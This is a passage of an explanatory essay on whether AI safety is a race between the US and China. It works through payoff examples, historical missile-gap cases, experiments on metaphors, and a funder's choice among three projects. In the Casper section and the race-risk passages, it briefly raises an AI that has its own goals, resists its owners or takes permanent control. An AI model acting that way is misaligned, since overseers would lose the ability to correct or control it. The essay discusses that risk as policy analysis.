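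Katja Grace, writing in TIME (2023), disputes a different premise, that one side can win by getting ahead. That is true of an ordinary arms race, she argues, but the winner of this one may be advanced AI itself. She compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person decides to sprint because someone else might sprint less carefully, although anyone who sprints could drown them all.

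In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add two older dangers to this loss of control: the country that starts the race may lose it, and the race may lead to war. Governments can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung had already argued that racing is not in any country's interest, because supporters of racing underestimate the risks, overestimate the prize and neglect cooperation.

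A small example with invented numbers shows how these premises combine. Suppose that a country which races is sure to build powerful AI first, and that its AI is safe with a probability of 80 percent. If it goes slowly, its own AI is safe with a probability of 90 percent, but there is a chance q that a rival gets there first with AI that is 80 percent safe. Using e for enmity again,

value of going slowly = (1 − q) × 0.9 + q × 0.8 × (1 − e)

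Racing is worth 0.8. If q is 20 percent and a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster, going slowly is worth only 0.72. If q stays at 20 percent but a rival's victory would be half as bad, the two options are equal. If a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster but q is only 10 percent, going slowly is slightly better. If Grace is right that haste is very dangerous, so that racing is safe only 60 percent of the time, going slowly is better even in the first case.

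Much therefore depends on q, and so on what China is doing. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's main plan for AI, doesn't mention AGI and concentrates on using AI throughout the economy. In its five-year plan, released in March 2026, China says only that it will "explore development paths" for AGI. The government also hasn't gathered computing power into one central project. Rendall and colleagues likewise conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than any human.

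This is fairly good evidence against a Chinese crash programme, though a government could keep one secret. It is weaker evidence about Chinese companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and their companies have much less money than their American rivals. On the available evidence, companies in both countries are competing hard, the American government describes the competition as a race for dominance, and the Chinese government seems to be pursuing something else.

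### Can talk of a race start one?

In reality, unlike in the example above, a country's choice can affect what its rival does. If the United States announces that it is racing, Chinese officials may decide that they must race too, and American officials can then cite that response as proof that there is a race. International relations scholars call this kind of spiral a security dilemma.

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the dangers of talking about a race from those of being in one. Either could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance, or increase the risk of conflict. They saw some truth in the talk of a race, since companies were already competing for scarce researchers and China had announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI. But they wanted AI researchers to help find ways of describing the field that would encourage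 collaboration.

American companies have used the race with China to argue for public money and against regulation. Transformer's account starts in 2017, when, according to the New Yorker, Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete with it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentions China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan, including as a reason to relax copyright rules.

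These examples show that companies used the race to ask for money and lighter regulation. The race could still be real, because a claim can be both profitable and true. Companies also disagreed about policy, with Anthropic using the rivalry to argue for export controls that Nvidia opposed. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind the Transformer article, so the article isn't independent of his earlier warning. Transformer is also connected to the dispute through its main funder, which it discloses is Coefficient Giving. Under its former name, Coefficient Giving supported two of the think tanks that influenced Biden's policy.

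There is much less evidence that the rhetoric changed Chinese behaviour. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said that the Action Plan's opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails, but this is one person's account. The effect of Chinese announcements on Washington is easier to see, because American fears of losing an AI race began with the plan China published in 2017.

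There are clearer examples in history of people racing an opponent who wasn't racing them. Haydn Belfield retells several in *Are you really in a race?* (2022), drawing mainly on the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear war planner, and Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb.

| Feared opponent | What people believed | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Nazi Germany, 1939–45 | It might build an atomic bomb first | It decided against a full programme in June 1942 |
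| Soviet bombers, 1954–57 | It would have hundreds that could reach America | It had 30 of the feared type in 1956, and they couldn't reach the mainland |
| Soviet long-range missiles, 1957–61 | It would have hundreds by 1961 | It had four, against about 40 American ones |
| American biological weapons, 1970s | The US would secretly keep its programme | President Nixon had ended the programme |

Belfield argues that the main effect of the mistake in each case was that dangerous weapons arrived sooner. The United States built more than 2,500 bombers, and the Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

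Readers of Belfield's essay raised two good objections. One was that physicists in 1939 couldn't know what Hitler would decide three years later, and a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been terrible enough to justify a sprint even if the odds of it were modest. Belfield agrees that the physicists were arguably right at the time. The other was that he picked cases that suited his argument, although governments have also underestimated their rivals. For example, American officials expected the Soviet Union to take a decade to build its first atomic bomb, and it took four years. He answers that he meant the cases as a cautionary tale, not an estimate of how often people overestimate their rivals. A later article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) also says that not every sprint for a new military technology is a mistake.

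Both efforts continued after people learned the truth about their rivals, which may be more relevant to AI. By late 1944 it was clear at Los Alamos that Germany had given up on building a bomb, yet Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left for that reason. In 1961 American intelligence discovered that the United States led the Soviet Union ten to one in long-range missiles, and the country kept building them. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states compete less when they learn that one is far ahead. But the model doesn't include groups like the Air Force, its contractors and the many analysts whose careers and budgets depended on the missile programme by 1961.

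### What is worth doing in each case

If the rivalry is real, safety measures that take little time become more valuable. Suppose one test gives excellent protection but delays a release by six months, while another gives most of the protection overnight. A developer without competitors might use the slower test, but one whose rival is a month behind will probably use only the fast one. Technical researchers can help by making good tests quicker, or by finding ways to build AI in which being reckless saves a developer little time. Publishing these methods also makes sense, because a rival that copies them becomes safer too.

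Agreements also become more valuable, because a competitor that slows down alone falls behind. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams. In their model, merging five hostile teams into two would cut the chance of disaster from 67 to 42 percent when all teams know one another's capabilities, though it would also leave control of AI in fewer hands. An agreement between states needs verification, since each side gains most if it cheats while the other complies. Engineers who can check what a data centre is being used for without exposing its owner's secrets are therefore especially useful in a real race.

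Sharing information requires more care in a race. Rivals are unlikely to learn how close they are to one another from reports about accidents and successful safeguards. They would learn this if each laboratory published its exact progress, which could be dangerous if a small lead decides the outcome.

If the race is partly a mistake, good intelligence about rivals is worth more than a faster programme. In the earlier example of a country choosing whether to race, with e at 1, suppose there is an even chance that its rival is sprinting. The chance of losing by going slowly is 40 percent if the rival is sprinting and zero if it isn't. If the country can't tell, racing is the better choice, with a value of 0.8. With reliable intelligence, it would race only against a sprinting rival and otherwise go slowly, which raises the average value to 0.85. Making the country's AI five percentage points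 safer at full speed would produce the same gain.

Belfield suggests watching whether leading researchers stop publishing, where computing power is and how it is used, and what governments spend. People who read Chinese and understand how China's ministries work could also correct claims about its plans before American policy is based on them. Their findings have to reach the public or Congress, not just a few officials. The 1961 estimate that disproved the missile gap was classified above top secret, so most people who believed in the gap couldn't read it.

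This work is most useful before a government commits to a sprint, since the evidence came too late to stop the missile programme. Some of it would be useful even if the race turned out to be real. An analyst who tracks large chip clusters could warn that China had started a crash programme, report that it hadn't, or later check that both countries were keeping an agreement.

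## Does describing AI safety as a race or a conflict distort priorities?

Calling AI safety a race can change the value of work only indirectly, by changing what people notice or how others act. A funder who thinks in terms of a race may focus on how soon a project will finish and overlook who will run it afterwards. Talk of a race can also draw a rival into one, as Rendall and colleagues warn.

Critics of this language say that it leads people to choose the wrong work. Their argument needs three premises:

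1. The words people use for a problem change their judgement about what to do.
2. Talk of races and conflicts favours certain kinds of work, such as quick technical projects and campaigns against opponents.
3. Those kinds of work are not the most valuable.

Describing AI safety as a race or a conflict is harmless if the wording hardly affects people's judgement, and does some good if it draws them into valuable work that others had neglected. Nobody can show that it draws people into less valuable work just by criticising the metaphor, because a project's value depends on what it achieves, what it costs and who else is doing it.

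### Do metaphors change people's judgement?

Psychologists have compared "war" and "race" as metaphors, though for climate change rather than AI safety. For *Metaphors for the War (or Race) Against Climate Change* (2017), Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau gave people, 3,000 Americans according to The Conversation, a short article about American efforts to cut carbon emissions. Different versions described a war against climate change, a race against it, or the issue of climate change. The country wanted to "combat" excessive energy use in the war version and to "go after" it in the race version.

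The war version made people see more urgency and risk than the race version did, and made them more willing to change their own behaviour, whether the article emphasised the near or the distant future. People who read the neutral version tended to fall in between. If the same applies to AI, someone who talks about a race in order to sound urgent might do better with no metaphor. But Flusberg and colleagues measured only self-reported attitudes and intentions, and didn't ask participants to choose between kinds of work.

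In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) had people read about rising crime in an invented city. One version called crime a beast and the other called it a virus, but the crime figures were the same in both. People who read the beast version more often suggested police and prisons as solutions, while those who read the virus version more often suggested tackling causes such as poverty and poor schools.

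In a later experiment in the series, participants had to choose one of four areas to investigate: education, the economy, the police or prisons. Of those who had read the beast metaphor, 40 percent chose the police or prisons, compared with 22 percent of those who had read the virus metaphor. With only 178 participants, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about four to 31 percentage points. Only 15 percent of participants said the metaphor had influenced them. The metaphor had no significant effect when it came at the end of the text instead of the beginning.

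*Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013) reported a similar effect on choices between specific policies, even among people who couldn't remember which metaphor they had read. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) followed up that study in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* and found no effect of metaphor in any of four experiments. They added a neutral version that described crime as a "problem". Their largest experiment had enough participants to detect a small effect.

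| Experiment | Participants | Beast: chose enforcement | Virus: chose enforcement | Neutral: chose enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky: suggest a solution | 485 | 74% | 56% | Not tested |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky: choose an area to investigate | 178 | 40% | 22% | Not tested |
| The same, with the metaphor at the end | 172 | 31% | 36% | Not tested |
| Steen and colleagues: most effective policy | 1,026 | 53% | 55% | 56% |

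Two of Steen and colleagues' experiments also measured opinions before people read the text. Reading about crime moved people towards enforcement whichever version they read, so the topic seems to have mattered more than the metaphor. The dispute continued when *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) reported replicating the original results.

The effect of a conflict framing may also depend on the audience. Gaele, Okonski and Martinez-Cruz (2025), in *The climate battle in America*, showed a war framing of climate change to 63 liberals and 63 conservatives. It frightened both groups, especially Republicans, but changed attitudes mainly among Democrats. An advocate who judged the message by how much it frightened people would have picked the wrong audience. The groups were small, so the finding is only suggestive, but it fits a review by Flusberg, Matlock and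 Thibodeau (2018). *War metaphors in public discourse* concludes that war metaphors attract attention and motivate people, but that their consequences depend too much on context to justify blanket verdicts for or against them.

A weak form of the first premise therefore has some support. Wording can change how urgent a problem feels and may change which solutions people look at first. But the evidence is too inconsistent to predict how a particular metaphor will affect a particular audience.

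### What experiments on AI have tested

No experiment seems to have tested whether calling AI safety a race or a conflict changes how people divide effort among kinds of work. The closest experiment is in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 survey of Americans by GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance. Participants read one of three messages or none. One message urged the United States to stay ahead of China, another warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, and the third combined that warning with an appeal to common humanity. They then said whether the country should invest more in military AI and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China.

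Most of the messages had little effect, but the plain warning about an arms race reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent. People saw little conflict between the two policies, as the correlation between their answers was only −0.05. However, GovAI had told every participant, including those who read no message, that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The experiment can therefore compare arguments about a race, but it can't show how people respond when nobody mentions one.

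Other studies vary something other than the description. Fernández Domingos and Han varied the risk, and *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares support for different kinds of regulation in seven countries. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk had the least in every demographic group. This is evidence against expecting talk of a final deadline to rouse the public, though the study compared topics rather than metaphors.

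In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely US voters, 57 percent preferred a ban on local data centres to data centres with no AI rules. Only 38 percent preferred the same ban, in the same words, to data centres with safeguards. That 19-point difference is about as large as the biggest effects in the crime experiments. A funder's choice may likewise depend as much on which projects are on the list as on how they are described.

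Researchers could test this by showing grantmakers the same proposals with different introductions and asking them to divide a budget. Steen and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 967 participants for a good chance of detecting a small effect. AI safety probably doesn't have that many grantmakers, so the test would have to rely on donors or students, who may be easier to sway than professional grantmakers.

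### Is there a finish line?

In a March 2025 essay, the computer scientist Stephen Casper argued in detail against thinking of AI safety as having a finish line. People in the field constantly ask each other about their "timelines", meaning how soon they expect transformative AI. Casper thinks the question assumes a single critical moment when humanity either secures a safe future or loses it, whereas he expects "a neverending, unsexy struggle".

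Casper argues that if AI becomes highly transformative and humanity survives, either one coalition will control the technology worldwide or it will spread. He considers worldwide control unlikely because power is embedded in global structures that are hard to overthrow, and because no country managed to dominate the world with nuclear weapons in the 1940s. Once AI has spread, he argues, some of its developers will almost inevitably be malicious or reckless.

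Aligning AI systems with their operators' intentions is then enough to prevent catastrophe only if the operators are reliably responsible and the interactions among many systems and institutions don't cause one. Casper compares this to nuclear technology, where engineers have largely solved the technical problem, since power stations reliably produce electricity and bombs reliably destroy cities when their users want them to. The danger of nuclear war remains because of institutions. He therefore wants the AI safety community to prioritize government capacity, transparency and accountability, and preparation for disasters.

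Readers objected that the essay left out the danger much of the field exists to prevent, an AI with its own goals. The nuclear comparison is weakest here, because a warhead can't decide to resist its owner. If an AI system could take control permanently, there is a real deadline, no matter how much work remains after it.

Another commenter expected the struggle to last a few decades at most, because much smarter systems would make most coordination problems solvable and today's institutional difficulties obsolete. In this view, people have a limited "crunch time" in which to influence what follows. Casper replied that people can easily use such views to justify harmful actions. He may be right, but that wouldn't make the forecast false. The forecast also depends on a large assumption, that whoever controls the smarter systems will want to solve everyone's coordination problems.

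Belief in a finish line has influenced policy. Transformer reports that in Washington, the fear that whoever built AGI first would dominate came with two other ideas, that AGI was imminent and that it would arrive suddenly. All three are forecasts, and someone who believed them would try to build AGI first even if nobody had ever used the word "race". Evidence that AI capabilities spread quickly might change that person's mind, but a different metaphor would do little.

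### Are governance and technical safety rivals?

Describing AI safety as a race that technical researchers must win can make governance look like a distraction, while describing it as a political struggle can make alignment research look like a favour to AI companies. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, thought Casper's essay encouraged the second mistake because its tone suggested that people should work on governance instead of alignment, as though one could gain only at the other's expense. Byrnes thinks both are necessary, and compares them to research on dangerous viruses, where some people should invent safer laboratories and make them cheap, others should persuade scientists to use them, and others should argue against doing the riskiest experiments at all.

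Casper answered that he doesn't oppose work on alignment, but he thinks leading companies and their allies give it more attention than its usefulness deserves. He also thinks alignment work brings advanced AI closer and makes misuse more harmful. He added that current alignment methods are more likely than not already good enough. Byrnes strongly disagrees because he expects future systems to be much harder to align. Much of their dispute is therefore about how difficult alignment is, and changing the language wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

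The exchange also gives reason to doubt that the alleged rivalry is common. Byrnes pointed out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early centre of alignment research, had moved to governance. He guessed that 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, was directing roughly equal numbers of people to governance and technical work. Another commenter did technical research because it suited their skills, but gave nearly all their donations to governance. These are anecdotes, but they describe people who distinguish the work they are good at from the work that is most needed.

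Casper attributes the emphasis on alignment to the fact that most people in the community trained to solve well-defined technical problems, and to the benefit AI companies get when the public fears the technology rather than the companies. If he is right, the emphasis would exist even if nobody had described AI safety as a race. The race metaphor doesn't consistently favour technical work either, since Amodei has used it to argue for export controls as well as interpretability research.

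A description may do more lasting harm once organisations build it into their structure. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the definition of a research field has stronger effects when funders, journals and university departments adopt its boundaries. A foundation with separate technical and governance programmes might turn down a proposal to develop a test for dangerous behaviour and write the rule that requires it, because the staff of each programme think the other should fund it. This would make the two fields rivals even if everyone at the foundation believed that each field needed the other.

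### Treating other people as opponents

Some writers fear that talk of a race makes enemies of people who could cooperate. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) argues that in-group and out-group thinking has intensified along with the AI race. Werner (2024) criticizes us-versus-them language in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* but accepts that it wins government support at home.

In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Richard Ngo (2024), who worked at OpenAI at the time, applies a similar criticism to the AI safety community. He calls the community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that increase its power, whatever its motives. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, tries to keep some research private, and favours people who share its concerns when hiring and making grants.

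Outsiders find it hard to tell whether such behaviour is selfish, so they often resist it either way. Ngo's examples of this backlash include conspiratorial journalism, a movement to speed up open-source AI, and criticism of billionaire philanthropy. The damage to the community's reputation builds up, and a tribal attitude makes it harder for everyone to find out what is true.

He suggests concentrating on legitimacy, for instance by informing the public or designing ways to prevent AI from concentrating power. He would also give more weight to whether decision-makers are competent and less to whether they already worry about AI, since more of them will start to worry as the technology improves. Above all, he warns people against thinking it is their job to *ensure* a good outcome. Someone with that attitude will try to control anybody who might spoil the plan, which will provoke resistance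 and lead them to seek even more control. He recommends contributions that make things more likely to go well if the rest of the world cooperates.

Ngo's examples show that backlash happened, but not that a gentler strategy would have prevented it. A later reviewer of his post doubted that it would, arguing that American politics polarises nearly every prominent issue, so campaigners have to accept some polarisation to get enough attention for laws to pass. Voters hadn't yet split along party lines by June 2026. The AI Policy Institute found that 82 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation.

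Describing AI safety as a conflict can even unite political opponents. *UK Compass*, a British study of political messages, reports that reining in billionaire tech power was the only framing of AI regulation it tested that appealed to both Green Party and Reform UK supporters. A campaign built on that framing might win votes that a call for cooperation would not, but it might also make it harder for AI companies' own safety researchers to support the resulting law in public.

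Caution also has drawbacks. Gabriel Alfour (2026) argues in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that most policymakers have never heard of extinction risk from AI, and that many policy organisations worry too much about seeming respectable. He is behind a plan by the campaign group ControlAI to tell policymakers about the risk directly. The plan is compatible with much of Ngo's advice, because someone can be blunt about a danger without treating the listener as an enemy.

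Some conflicts of interest are real, however, and polite language won't remove them. Companies lobby against rules that would cost them money, and a safety campaigner who assumes they mean well will be badly prepared. But an opponent on one bill may be an ally on the next. Anthropic, for example, opposed a mandate for interpretability tests but supported California's transparency law. Asking what each party would gain or lose from a particular proposal is therefore more useful than classing it as an ally or an opponent. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) lists conditions that make cooperation easier, including little advantage from refusing to cooperate and large losses for everyone if nobody cooperates. Sharing warnings about a new kind of cyberattack may meet those conditions, but limiting the size of each company's next model is much less likely to.

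### Speed and mistakes that can't be undone

Describing AI safety as a race suggests that speed is good and that pausing to check the direction wastes time. Critics of space-race comparisons say they make technology seem zero-sum, put pressure on governments to regulate less, and favour high technology over social problems. But the space race also led the United States to create a new public institution, NASA.

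*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) examines the strongest political use of the race framing, the claim that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead, which Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". The claim makes sense only if a lead in AI lasts, rules slow developers considerably, and getting ahead without safeguards makes the country safer. Abiri disputes all three assumptions. He says, for example, that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in 13 months, so a country could permanently lose its safeguards in exchange for an advantage that disappears within a year or so.

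Congress considered something like this trade in 2025, when supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws warned that the US would otherwise lose the AI race to China. The moratorium didn't become law. Voters don't seem to find the argument persuasive either. Change Research surveyed 1,741 registered voters in February 2026 for *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* and found that they consistently chose rules even if America might lose its lead as a result. As Abiri suggests, race framing may therefore influence policy more by giving companies and politicians who already oppose regulation a patriotic argument against it than by changing the public's mind.

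*Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) is a collection of essays from the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge. In it, Martha Lane Fox, a digital entrepreneur and member of the House of Lords, argues that trying to "win" at AI distracts from building institutions, safeguards and public readiness. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war, shows that domestic pressure can keep states in a competition as much as any real strategic need. Verity Harding, who directs the project, accepts that nations will compete but thinks the arms-race framing encourages nationalism and sidelines countries such as the United Kingdom.

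In another essay in the collection, Taro Kono, a former foreign minister of Japan, complicates the case against urgency. He uses his country's experience to warn that middle powers can lose influence if they are complacent about new technology. A slow response can be as hard to reverse as a hasty one, because other countries may already have written the standards.

The more useful distinction is between reversible and irreversible steps. A temporary reporting rule or a one-year fellowship for engineers can begin quickly, because a government can let it expire if it fails. Deciding whether to publish the weights of a dangerous model (the numbers needed to run it) deserves more time, because nobody can recall every copy. Describing AI safety as a race does harm when it makes people rush irreversible decisions, but it could help a legislature that has spent two years debating a reversible one.

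### One funder, three descriptions

Suppose a foundation has $6 million, enough to support one project for three years. It could pay for engineers to work at a regulator, for a team of alignment researchers, or for a project on how to verify a treaty that limits AI training.

If the foundation thinks of AI safety as a race, it looks for areas that are behind and projects that can start quickly. The alignment team could begin next month, while the regulator would need a year to create the posts. The treaty project looks slowest because there is no treaty to verify. But a funder who thinks institutions are furthest behind could use the same metaphor to justify funding the regulator.

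If the foundation sees AI safety as a conflict, it asks which side each project helps. If AI companies are the opponents, the regulator looks best and the alignment team looks suspicious, because the companies can use its results. If China is the opponent, the treaty project may look naive, or it may look essential because nobody should trust an opponent without inspections.

If the foundation thought of AI safety as maintenance, it would look for needs that recur. The regulator would rank high because every new model needs testing. An alignment method may need replacing when developers change how they build models. The treaty project would rank lower because it prepares for a need that doesn't exist yet.

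Each description contains a reason that survives in plain language and another that depends on the metaphor.

| Description | Reason that survives | Reason that disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Some protection may have to exist by a certain date, so a project's starting time matters | "Safety is behind." A large gap doesn't show that the next $6 million would close much of it |
| Conflict | Somebody who stands to lose may block the project or cheat on the treaty | "Don't help the other side." A rival's safer AI can make everyone safer |
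| Maintenance | Somebody has to pay the engineers after the third year | "The work is never finished." A good verification method could last for decades |

The remaining reasons don't settle which project is best, because the foundation still has to estimate how likely each danger is. Suppose that exactly one of three futures will happen, and that the foundation values the projects as follows, in invented units.

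| | An irreversible AI failure threatens within three years | The US and China seriously negotiate limits | Smaller failures continue for years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's engineers | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Alignment team | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Treaty verification | 1 | 12 | 1 |

If the chances are really 20, 15 and 65 percent, the regulator's engineers are worth 7.5 units on average, the alignment team 4.85 and the treaty project 2.65. If race talk leads the foundation to put the first chance at 30 percent and the last at 55, it still chooses the regulator's engineers, so the distortion does no harm. If race talk leads it to put the first chance at 60 percent and the last at 25, it chooses the alignment team and loses about a third of the value it could have had.

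The choice changes when the chance of an irreversible failure passes about 40 percent. If the true chance is higher, thinking of AI safety as maintenance would be a serious mistake, and describing it as a race might correct that. If the chance of an irreversible failure stays at 20 percent, treaty verification becomes the best choice once the chance of serious negotiations passes about 44 percent. The foundation would therefore benefit more from talking to a diplomat who knows whether either government wants to negotiate than from finding a better metaphor.

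The foundation's staff shouldn't rely on noticing when a metaphor has swayed them, since few participants in the crime experiments noticed. They could ask each applicant to state, without metaphors, what the project will change and by when, who might try to stop it, and what happens when the money runs out. Reading those answers before the applicant's pitch would also be sensible, because Thibodeau and Boroditsky's metaphor had no significant effect when it came after the facts. That is only one result, but changing the reading order takes no extra work.
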